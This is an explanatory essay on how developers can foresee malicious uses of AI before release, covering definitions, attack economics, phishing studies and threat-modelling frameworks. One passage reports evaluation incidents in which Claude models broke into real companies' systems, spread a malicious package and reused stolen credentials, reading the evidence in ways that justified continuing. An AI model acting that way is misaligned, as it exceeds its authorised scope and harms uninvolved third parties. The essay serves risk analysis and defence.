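# Anticipating malicious uses of AI systems before deployment: digital, political and physical security risks

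## Malicious use, dual use and the three kinds of security

Malicious use of artificial intelligence, or "misuse" for short, is the use of an AI system with intent to compromise the security of a person, group or society. A criminal may use one to break into a company's computers, a government to track its critics, or an armed group to steer a drone. Developers try to foresee such uses before they release a system, while they can still change it or hold it back. To do that, they need to know what counts as misuse, which is harder to define than these examples suggest.

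### The 2018 report and its definition

In February 2017, Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired a two-day workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". It brought together specialists in AI safety, computer security, drones, autonomous weapons and counter-terrorism. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), the 26-author report that followed a year later, defines malicious use "loosely" to cover every practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society.

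They considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. Most of the report was forecast, including its main argument that AI would let more people attack more targets at lower cost. They knew of no publicly documented computer attack that had used AI. Eight years later, there are many. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These fall into seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance and fraud.

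Because the definition depends on intention, it excludes accidents and unintended bias in algorithms. Brundage and colleagues also set aside indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise between parties who mean no harm, for example when competitors neglect safety to stay ahead of each other or armies' autonomous weapons escalate a conflict faster than anyone wanted. They called these threats "real, important, and urgent" but left them to others.

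*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts the risks of AI partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because the remedies differ. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well against mistakes but less well against an adversary, who looks for the case that the tests missed.

Later documents draw nearly the same distinction in different words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines malicious use as using something to intentionally cause harm, and treats malfunctions and society-wide effects separately. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, covers deliberate misuse that harms public safety or national security and excludes accidents. The small differences between these definitions matter in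 awkward cases.

### Three domains

Brundage and colleagues divide malicious uses of AI by what an attacker damages. Digital security is the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems, meaning that outsiders cannot read the data, nobody alters it without permission, and the system works when its users need it. Physical security is the safety of people and infrastructure from attacks in the physical world. Political security is a society's ability to hold truthful, free and productive discussions of public matters and to "legitimately implement broadly just and beneficial policies". Political security will always be harder to test for than the other two, because deciding whether a policy is broadly just takes political judgement, while an engineer can check whether someone has altered a database.

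The three domains overlap, as the paper notes. One of its examples is the 2016 hacking of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, a computer intrusion that caused political damage. Anyone assessing only whether a model can write persuasive propaganda would miss hacking as another way to cause political harm.

The emphasis within the domains has also changed. The 2018 chapter on physical security is almost entirely about drones and other robots. Biological and chemical weapons also fit that domain's definition, and by 2026 they had become one of the four kinds of malicious use that Bengio and colleagues cover in separate sections.

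### Dual use

A technology is dual-use when the same capability serves both beneficial and harmful ends. An older, narrower sense of the term contrasts civilian with military uses. Brundage and colleagues write that AI is "dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is", so researchers may be unable to avoid producing work that someone can use to cause harm.

The clearest example of dual use in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" is a program that finds flaws in software, because the same list of flaws shows the software's owner what to repair and an intruder how to get in. Similarly, a drone that can deliver a parcel on its own is not far from one that can deliver explosives. Surveillance tools can catch terrorists or oppress ordinary citizens, and content filters can bury fake news or manipulate opinion. In these last two examples, a single owner can do both things with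 the same installation and gradually move from one to the other, which is why the paper suggests that the difference may sometimes lie only in the extent of the use or in the safeguards around it.

Brundage and colleagues looked to older dual-use technologies for guidance and found cryptography the most similar to AI. Both consist of algorithms, run on general-purpose hardware, have a very wide range of legitimate applications and can protect as well as harm. Because governments had difficulty restricting cryptography through export controls, the group advised against trying the same with AI, or at least urged great caution.

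Legal texts can define "dual-use" much more narrowly. NIST's draft uses "dual-use foundation model", a phrase from a US executive order, to mean a large general-purpose model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Nearly every AI model is dual-use in the general sense, but only a few meet this definition.

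If a capability does not reveal the purpose it will be used for, a definition of misuse has to consider the user's intent. The 2018 definition does this, which is its strength but also causes it difficulties.

### Hard cases

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their networks and find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Within agreed limits, a tester may do much of what a criminal would do. This is plainly not malicious use, because the owner has given permission and the findings are used for defence. But neither fact is visible in the request that the tester types into an AI system, and a criminal can type the same words and claim the same job. The definition of malicious use applies to people and projects, while a developer has to judge individual requests. Refusing all such requests would turn away the defenders as well.

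Definitions of malicious use differ on whether they cover a government that lawfully uses AI to watch dissidents. Brundage and colleagues count state surveillance to suppress dissent among the threats to political security, and they judge harm "from the victim's point of view", so a law permitting the surveillance does not excuse it. Taken literally, that standard would also condemn the surveillance of a man planning a bombing. Their description of the political domain separates the two cases by referring to free discussion and just policies, but people will disagree about how to apply those terms. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent, which excludes a security ministry that builds its own surveillance system and uses it as intended. NIST's definition refers to "national security", which the same ministry would probably claim to be protecting.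 The definition from Brundage and colleagues is better for this case, although it relies on political judgement.

An election campaign that runs a synthetic advertisement without disclosing that it is synthetic is closer to the border of malicious use. Its aim of winning votes is legitimate. If the software only supplied a sunset or a cheering crowd, it is hard to see whose security the campaign meant to compromise. But if the advertisement shows an opponent making a speech she never made, and the campaign wants viewers to believe it, the campaign is deliberately attacking truthful debate and the definition applies. The classification depends on what the makers wanted people to believe, so missing disclosure is not decisive by itself. Fair-minded people would disagree about many advertisements that fall between these two examples.

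A model can also act as an intruder would when no person wanted it to. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026 and disclosed a fourth incident in September. In each incident, Anthropic was measuring a Claude model's hacking skill with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration.

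When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, it attacked a real company with the same name and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database. An unreleased research model broke into another firm's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

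For the companies affected, these incidents were break-ins, but they were not malicious use, because neither Anthropic nor the contractor that built the exercises intended to harm them. How to classify them instead is less clear. Shah and colleagues distinguish a mistake, where an AI system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, where it does so knowingly and against its developer's intent. In July Anthropic leaned towards the first reading, describing the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

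In September Anthropic revised that view. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points within the original record, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models read the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to evade oversight. Opus 4.7 was a milder case. In its written reasoning, it recognised that the target company was real but took it to be part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Security testing differs from a criminal attack in being authorised, and none of the original instructions had stated which systems the model was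 allowed to attack.

The label matters because it helps identify the remedy. Checking who the users were would not have prevented any of these four incidents, but Anthropic believes that isolating the test machines from the internet would have. The incidents are still relevant to misuse, because a model that can break into a stranger's systems by accident can also do it for a user who asks.

### Models, systems and forms of access

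Anthropic ran these exercises without the filters and monitoring used in its public products, although the models in the three July cases had kept their safety training. This shows the difference between a model and a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters, also known as weights, which are the numbers adjusted by training, and an architecture, which is the structure of calculations that uses them. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface through which people or programs reach it. Under recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model likewise needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. According to the European Commission, an AI agent, which uses tools and acts with little supervision, will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system.

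The boundary between an AI model and an AI system can be unclear. Most official definitions derive from those of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* traces how successive revisions made them more ambiguous. When one company modifies another's product, it may therefore be unclear whether the change affects the model or only the parts around it, and so which company is responsible for the result.

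For misuse, the location of the safeguards matters most. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the model itself. Filters, monitoring and account checks are part of the system around it, so they don't apply to someone who obtains only the model.

How much access people get to a model depends on how it is released, and Bengio and colleagues list seven levels. At the first, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next three offer access through an application, access through a programming interface (API), which lets customers connect their own software, and access that also lets customers adapt the model with further training. At these four levels, the weights stay on machines that the company controls, so it can watch for abuse and close accounts. From the fifth level on, anyone can download the weights and run the model privately, and the last two levels add the training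 data and code. Users of such an open-weight model can retrain it to undo its refusals. They can also study it, adapt it to a neglected language or keep confidential data on their own computers, which is why many researchers value open release.

The weights of a closed model may be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

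### Why the time before release matters

Some precautions are cheaper if developers take them early. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective at preventing malicious retraining as adding defences after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. A developer who has already trained the model would have to train it again, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Early precautions also have wider effects. NIST points out that the first developer knows the design best and can reduce risks across the many applications that other firms later build on the model.

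How much a developer can fix after release depends on how users access the model. A company that runs its model as a service can add a filter for every user at once, or withdraw the model. If the weights have been published, nobody can recall them. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but determined ones will find the model elsewhere, and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Anyone who has a copy can therefore still put it to harmful uses that the developer failed to foresee.

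Misuse is still hard to foresee because people put general-purpose models to uses that their developers never considered, a problem NIST lists first among the obstacles to managing misuse. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, which developers also face. Precautions taken before the evidence is in may turn out to be useless or even harmful, but waiting for proof leaves people exposed. Releasing a model to progressively larger groups eases the dilemma somewhat, because the developer can learn from early users before expanding access. Once the developer makes the model's weights public, however, it can no longer control access to them.

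## How AI changes what an attacker can do

Brundage and colleagues had hardly any cases of AI misuse to study in 2018, so they identified six properties of AI that matter for security and inferred from them how threats would change if nobody developed adequate defences. Each prediction depends on particular properties, so later evidence can support one part of the argument and undermine another.

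### The argument of the 2018 report

The six properties are as follows:

- AI is dual-use.
- It is efficient and scalable. A trained system can do some tasks faster or more cheaply than a person, and more computing power or more copies let it do them many more times. Once someone has built a face recognition system, for example, it can watch many cameras for much less than the cost of human analysts.
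- It can exceed human ability, as it already had at chess and Go.
- It can increase anonymity and psychological distance, because someone who hands a task to a machine need not be present or look at the victim.
- It spreads quickly, since software and research findings are easier to obtain than hardware. In 2018, researchers often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks.
- It has weaknesses of its own. An adversary can corrupt the data a system learns from, for instance, or change a few pixels so that a program misreads a stop sign that any driver would recognise.

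From these properties, Brundage and colleagues predicted that existing threats would expand, new threats would appear and the typical character of attacks would change.

| Prediction | Properties that support it |
|---|---|
| *Existing threats expand* | |
| More people can carry out a familiar attack | Efficiency, rapid spread |
| Capable attackers strike more often | Scalability |
| More targets become worth attacking | Efficiency, scalability, rapid spread |
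| More people are willing to attack | Anonymity, psychological distance |
| *New threats appear* | Abilities beyond human ones, AI's own weaknesses |
| *The typical attack changes* | |
| More effective | Efficiency, scalability, abilities beyond human ones |
| More finely targeted | Efficiency, scalability |
| Harder to attribute | Anonymity |
| More often aimed at AI systems | AI's own weaknesses, together with wider use of AI |

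The table omits dual use because the whole argument depends on it and it favours neither attackers nor defenders. Efficiency and scalability support the most predictions. If AI never surpassed people at anything, familiar attacks could still become cheaper and more common, but there would be less reason to expect new ones, such as a swarm of drones too large for human pilots to steer.

The prediction that AI will make attacks harder to attribute does not hold in every case. An autonomous weapon lets an assassin stay away from the scene, but a person who uses a company's hosted model leaves a record with that company. Someone running an open-weight model at home leaves no such record.

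### The trade-off between scale and tailoring

Brundage and colleagues' main example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster uses a victim's personal details to write them a believable message. It works better than sending everyone the same message but takes far more labour, so attackers have had to choose between reaching many people and persuading a few.

The report cites *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) for this trade-off. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, wanted to explain why so few internet users were harmed even though many neglected basic precautions. He distinguished scalable attacks, whose cost hardly rises with the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. In his model, the reward is the number of people attacked times the share who fall for it times the average value taken from each victim,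 and profit is the reward minus the cost.

When tailoring an attack gets cheaper, attackers can profit from less lucrative victims. Suppose, for illustration, that a tailored attempt costs $50 and succeeds one time in ten. Each success then costs $500 on average, so the attack is profitable only against victims who yield more than that. If the cost of an attempt falls to $1 and the success rate stays the same, each success costs $10, and anyone who yields more than $10 becomes a profitable target.

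In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, a successful attack earns a fraudster 1,000 from each of 10 rich residents and 40 from each of the other 990. One attack in ten succeeds, regardless of its cost. If each attack costs 50, the fraudster can expect to make 500 by attacking the 10 rich residents but would lose 45,540 by attacking everyone else. If each attack costs 1, attacking the whole town yields an expected profit of 3,960, three quarters of it from people who were not worth attacking before.

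Herley's figures show how large the gap used to be. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. For that sum, an attacker who earned the minimum wage and spent an hour on each victim could reach only 386 people. Herley cites an experiment in which tailoring raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%, but that 4.5-fold improvement does not make up for reaching about 900,000 times fewer people. Tailoring would have paid for itself in the spam campaign only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each message.

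AI has made it much cheaper to personalise phishing emails. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested automatically personalised emails on 7,700 participants. The emails cost about $0.03 each and drew almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, gives the figure as 2.4 times and reports that messages written by people still succeeded most often. The true effect could be larger, because the participants had received security training and knew they were in a study, and the researchers used only simple models.

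*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with 101 participants, in which AI and human experts each got 54% of recipients to click, against 12% in the control group. The tie is only approximate because each of the four groups was so small. Neither experiment showed AI exceeding human skill, and its advantage was lower cost.

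Three cents is still 1,500 times Herley's limit for the spam campaign, so AI has not made tailoring worthwhile for the least valuable targets. The people newly at risk are worth too little to justify an hour of a criminal's time but far more than an average recipient of spam. Automation also requires upfront development work, which the researchers put at roughly 260 hours in an earlier version of the 101-person study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They estimated that AI would be more profitable than human experts for a group of around 5,000 people.

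*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) applies the same economics to software. Criminals have concentrated on widely used programs because finding a flaw takes skilled labour. If a model can do that work cheaply, programs with only thousands of users become worth attacking too. Some of the attacks in the paper were still too expensive to carry out widely in 2025, but the researchers expected falling prices to change that.

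In digital security, the prediction that AI would expand existing threats has so far held up better than the prediction that it would introduce new ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI has mainly made existing kinds of cyberattack faster or larger in scale. Its effect on the number of attacks remains unknown, because better detection can also increase the number recorded.

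### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can also use AI's efficiency and scalability. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. The model was much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared these firms mainly with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude.

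The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Disclosure can direct attackers to flaws, but the share exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. Most of that drop came from flaws that attackers were already exploiting at the time of disclosure, which suggests that defenders were finding more flaws before attackers did.

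But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so their share fell only because the total number of disclosed flaws grew. Mosk's results are therefore good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that attackers did worse than before. He also could not observe whether users installed the repairs.

Defenders had a head start in this case because Anthropic restricted access. Brundage and colleagues had proposed a similar arrangement in 2018, in which trusted organisations might share offensive AI research among themselves to find vulnerabilities. Glasswing shows that a developer can slow the spread of a capability, at least for a while, by keeping the model on its own machines. But firms without access then have to protect themselves with weaker tools.

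AI also makes extra work for defenders. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how language models can take seconds to write a plausible but false report of a software flaw that human experts need hours or days to check. Defensive AI agents have their own weaknesses, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

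Organisations with little money and old equipment are in the worst position. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that they face attackers who use AI but cannot adopt AI defences themselves. Brundage and colleagues had the same worry about small businesses, poorer states and individuals, who would depend on cheap defences or on protection built into the products they already use.

### Does cheap access create willing attackers?

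A tool that lets more people commit a crime will not necessarily lead more people to commit it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) examined data from underground cybercrime communities and found only limited changes. Criminals were using AI for low-profit schemes, simple click fraud and automating some of their logistics. Many had also taken up "vibe coding", where a person describes a program and a model writes it, but only those already skilled used it effectively. This counts against the idea that AI quickly turns novices into capable attackers, although the findings describe an early stage of adoption.

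The same researchers suggest that AI may increase cybercrime mostly indirectly, if layoffs and a weak job market push skilled programmers into it. Brundage and colleagues excluded threats from mass unemployment, so their framework would not cover this one.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that psychological distance will make people more willing to attack. It cites the frequent post-traumatic stress among military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets and pull the trigger. Removing that experience might remove a deterrent. This is a reasonable guess, but the trauma of people who did carry out attacks is weak evidence of how many others held back.

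In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people instruct machines to do tasks that rewarded cheating. People asked for more cheating when they could do so without telling the machine exactly what to do. This supports the link between delegation and wrongdoing, though cheating in an experiment is very different from violence. The finding also suggests that part of the effect would disappear if a criminal had to spell out what the system should do.

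### Steps that AI does not speed up

An attack usually has several steps, and making one cheaper helps the attacker only until another becomes the main obstacle. In the town of 1,000 people, suppose each attempt originally cost 50, of which 10 paid for work that AI cannot do. Even if AI did the rest for free, each attempt would still cost 10 and be profitable only against victims worth over 100. Attacking the 990 ordinary residents, worth 40 each, would again lose money.

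In fraud, the obstacle has often been turning access to an account into money. Herley explained in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014) that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who pass the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Because each mule is useful only once or twice, the supply of mules limited this kind of fraud more than the supply of stolen passwords, which reportedly sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. Better phishing messages would produce more passwords but would not increase the supply of mules.

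Recent evidence from the underground forum Dread fits this account. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divided the forum's discussions of fraud into six stages and looked for mentions of AI in each. Most of the more than 1,000 mentions concerned building up capabilities, and only 8 concerned carrying out the fraud or extracting the money. But people may use AI tools without discussing them, so the forum is an imperfect guide to practice.

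These limits may not last. Brundage and colleagues expected criminals to automate payment processing and conversations with ransomware victims too, and each step that AI takes over reduces the human work an attack still requires.

### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is a way to assess whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. The concept comes from military studies and compares how much each side must invest to win. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces an early formal version to Glaser and Kaufmann in 1998. In 2019 Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the concept to cybersecurity and asked what happens when both sides invest more.

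Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends on the technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found wide variation among military examples, with missiles likely to favour the attacker. Defenders also cannot count on winning merely because they have the better model. The paper gives an example from biology, where even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one.

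Brundage and colleagues analysed the balance but left it unresolved, for several reasons:

- They could not predict technical progress, attackers' strategies, or what governments and companies would do.
- A defence may exist but cost too much, as drones built to catch other drones might.
- The people whom insecure products harm are often unable to make those products safer.
- Manipulation of people is likely to be much harder to prevent than attacks on computers.
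- The co-authors disagreed among themselves, and expected that only more data would settle many of their disputes.

They did predict that defences are likely to prevail where solutions are visible, need little new coordination and suit existing incentives. Glasswing's members, unlike a small hospital with old computers, come close to meeting those conditions, since large software companies can repair their own products and have good reason to do so.

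In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn doubts that it is useful to ask whether the balance favours attackers or defenders. He notes that "balance" can refer to the likelihood of attack, the extent of damage or the difficulty of attacking, among other things, and argues that the aim is to shift it towards defence whatever the answer. That is sensible advice for general policy, but a developer deciding whether to release a particular capability still has to judge which side it will help more.

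### How far ahead the forecasts saw

The 2018 report covered the five years to early 2023. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so general-purpose language models came into wide public use just before that period ended. Brundage and colleagues foresaw several of their uses, including messages that imitate the style of a victim's contacts and chatbots that win people's trust through long conversations.

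Brundage and colleagues did not foresee that one program would soon do so many different jobs. Most of their scenarios involve specialised tools. In one, an AI system works out which advertisement will tempt a particular office worker, but a human freelancer has to create the malicious software. The report's conclusion does mention powerful systems with a "just add your own goals" property, which would need little expertise to use. This fairly describes where general-purpose models were heading, but they placed such systems in the longer term. They offered their scenarios as illustrations, not definitive forecasts, so not every omission should count as an error.

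Experts have continued to underestimate the pace of AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

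Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He expected faster progress than most, yet models reached 94% by September. The AI researchers in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 were much further off. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

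Other forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* judged the median predictions in one survey to be mostly good. For example, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual year-end result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark and the one most relevant to misuse, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low, though a miss on a single benchmark could be bad luck.

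Todd also found that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point. Predicting what a model will be able to do is therefore different from predicting when it will change what people do, and the criminal forums show a similar lag between capability and use. Developers have good reason to expect dangerous capabilities earlier than the typical expert does, but they can't infer from that alone how soon attackers will use those capabilities well.

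## Foreseeable misuse and threat models

Forecasts of AI progress help a developer judge when a dangerous capability may arrive, but working out who would abuse it, and how, requires other methods. European Union law requires some of this work.

### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, to assess the risks of the system's intended use and of its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3 defines such misuse as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems".

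The definition does not depend on intent, so it covers careless and mistaken use as well as hostile use. A manager who uses applicant-screening software to choose whom to dismiss is misusing it in the Act's sense, although she does not mean to compromise anyone's security. The Act's concept is also narrower than malicious use in one respect because, like the definition from Shah and colleagues, it excludes a ministry that tracks dissidents with a system built for that purpose, regardless of how the Act's other rules treat such a system.

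The definition is hard to apply to general-purpose models. Under the Act, the provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A recruitment tool's purpose can be stated in one sentence. A chatbot that can draft a letter or repair a program has no comparably specific purpose, so it is hard to say which uses fall outside what the provider intended. The provider can publish a policy forbidding fraud and hacking to make clear that it does not intend those uses, but writing the policy does not help it foresee what kind of fraud people will attempt.

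For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act's rules concern consequences more than behaviour. Providers must assess "systemic risks", which the Act defines partly by "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, fundamental rights and other public interests. This standard is more workable because a provider whose model is good at hacking can foresee that someone may use it to disrupt a hospital, without knowing who. To design a test, however, the provider still has to decide what abilities to assume the attacker has and which steps of the attack to examine.

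### Listing misuses at the design stage

Software engineers had ways of listing hostile uses long before language models. *Eliciting Security Requirements with Misuse Cases* (Sindre and Opdahl, 2005) sets out one of the best known, the misuse case. It builds on the use case, a standard tool of software design that describes the steps a user takes to get something done, such as ordering from an online shop. A misuse case describes the steps someone takes to harm the shop or its customers. Designers draw both in the same diagram, with misuse cases in inverted colours.

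To find misuse cases, analysts first list what is valuable in the system and set security goals for it. They then consider who might want to defeat those goals and what these people would do, assess the risks, and write requirements to counter them. Because each misuse case appears beside the function it threatens, designers can change the function before anyone builds it.

Opdahl and Sindre later compared their own method with attack trees, in which an analyst writes an attacker's goal at the top of a page and branches down into the ways of reaching it. Their *Experimental Comparison of Attack Trees and Misuse Cases for Security Threat Identification* (2009) describes two experiments, with 28 and 35 participants. People found more threats with attack trees, especially when they had no ready-made diagram of the system's ordinary uses to start from. They liked the two methods about equally,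 and those who liked a method more did not do better with it. A design team's satisfaction with an exercise is therefore poor evidence that it found the threats that matter.

A team may also overlook whole kinds of attacker. Tamara Denning, Batya Friedman and Tadayoshi Kohno of the University of Washington designed the Security Cards (2013) for this problem. The 42 cards cover the human impact of an attack and the adversary's motives, resources and methods, and a group sorts and combines them while discussing its own system. In *Threat Modeling* (2018), Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute judged that the cards bring up nearly every type of threat but also many false positives. A different exercise, in which the team invents a few detailed hostile characters, produced few false positives but missed some types of threat. The choice depends on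 whether wasted effort or missed threats would be worse for the team.

Past incidents can also help developers anticipate misuse. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses media reports to sort about 200 incidents from January 2023 to March 2024 into a taxonomy of tactics. The most common tactics were imitating people's likenesses and faking evidence, usually to sway opinion, defraud someone or make money, and few required much technical skill. The taxonomy mainly covers the first year or so of widely used generative AI. Journalists are more likely to notice a faked video than a quiet computer intrusion, and the models of the time could do little hacking by themselves, so a developer who had relied on those incidents alone would have prepared too little for later threats such as AI-driven hacking.

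Software can also prompt designers to consider harms as they write the instructions for a new AI application. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presented a tool that shows them news reports of related incidents and uses a language model to suggest possible uses, the people affected and the harms that might follow. Designers can edit these suggestions. In a study of 42 people who build prototypes of such applications, participants became better at identifying harms on their own after using the tool. However, they may not have become better at predicting which harms will happen, and many of the tool's suggestions concern unintended harms such as bias rather than deliberate misuse.

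### The elements of a threat model

Methods like these can identify far more possible misuses than a developer can test. A threat model narrows the list by linking each misuse to someone who could carry it out and to the steps they would have to take.

NIST's draft guideline on misuse risk advises developers to write "threat profiles" before training a model. Each profile identifies the threat actors, the chain of tasks they must complete, how the model's capabilities are relevant to each task, and the resulting harm. It helps to list the actor's aim and resources separately, though NIST treats them as part of the actor.

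One capability may need several threat profiles. In NIST's example, a criminal organisation and a state might use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways. An actor's aim affects what it needs from a model. Criminals who want a ransom must eventually reveal the attack to the victim, whereas spies would prefer to remain undetected. An actor's money, time, equipment and helpers determine which tasks it could already do without AI.

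The path to harm matters because a model usually helps with only part of it. NIST points out that many harms also require physical infrastructure, a means of distribution or complicated work in the physical world, and that controls on dangerous materials may affect the risk much more than the model does. A threat model should therefore identify which step holds the actor back, such as the need for money mules in bank fraud.

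People who agree on how AI could be misused may still disagree about how much difference it would make. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes an argument by the writer Holden Karnofsky that hardly anyone both knows how to make a biological weapon and wants to use one, but AI could give people with the motive the skills they lack. This argument assumes that skill is the limiting factor. However, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* notes that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. If most of them would choose a simpler weapon anyway, a model that supplied the missing skill would change fewer plans than the argument suggests. But even one exception could be catastrophic, so the historical pattern is more reassuring about the typical terrorist than about the worst case.

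To write profiles before a model exists, a developer has to guess what it will be able to do. NIST advises studying "proxy models", similar models already in use, for evidence of how people have misused them and how well their safeguards worked. Weaker models are also informative, since a stronger model will probably present any risk that a weaker one already does. This approach suits abilities that improve gradually but may miss those that appear suddenly. NIST therefore suggests measuring capabilities more often during development when forecasts are uncertain, and letting experts experiment with partly trained versions.

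NIST also wants developers to record how they selected their profiles, why they think the set is adequate and how they will update it. For earlier models, it wants them to compare their predictions with what happened. Outsiders would learn the most from this comparison, because nothing else NIST lists here would show how well a developer predicts misuse.

### What threat models borrow from computer security

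The idea of an attack as a chain of stages comes from computer security. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the US defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Defenders try to interrupt the attacker at any of these stages, so the model helps them decide where to put their effort.

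MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK, which describes attackers' tactics observed in real incidents. Security teams use it to imitate particular groups of attackers in exercises and to find gaps in their own defences. A companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems, so it is most relevant where the AI is the target.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, James Zhang objects that these frameworks describe what attackers have already done. He argues that this is useful for investigating an incident but less useful before release, when a developer has to reason about people who have not yet acted. *Dark Speculation* uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the broader mistake of inferring future risks only from past experience.

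The objection is right about who will attack and whom they will target, but weaker about how they will attack. Personalised phishing was familiar long before language models reduced the work it requires. A catalogue of past attacks would have included the technique but contained little evidence that people of modest means would become worthwhile targets. Someone who uses AI to break into a network still has to find a way in and avoid detection, so a list of those steps remains useful for identifying where AI might help.

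### NIST's threat model for computer attacks

NIST uses the older frameworks in this way in its cyber appendix. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the agency added the appendix in the second draft, released in January 2025 after more than 70 experts commented on the first.

The appendix begins by grouping attackers, because there are too many to consider individually and they differ too much to treat alike. NIST distinguishes state-linked hackers from criminals who want money, then divides each group by sophistication and aim. A sophisticated group may write its own tools or exploit flaws still unknown to the software's maker, while a less sophisticated one relies on ready-made tools. Criminals may want a ransom or trade secrets, while states may want to spy or sabotage. NIST also mentions sellers of hacking tools, politically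 motivated "hacktivists" and individuals who simply want to cause harm.

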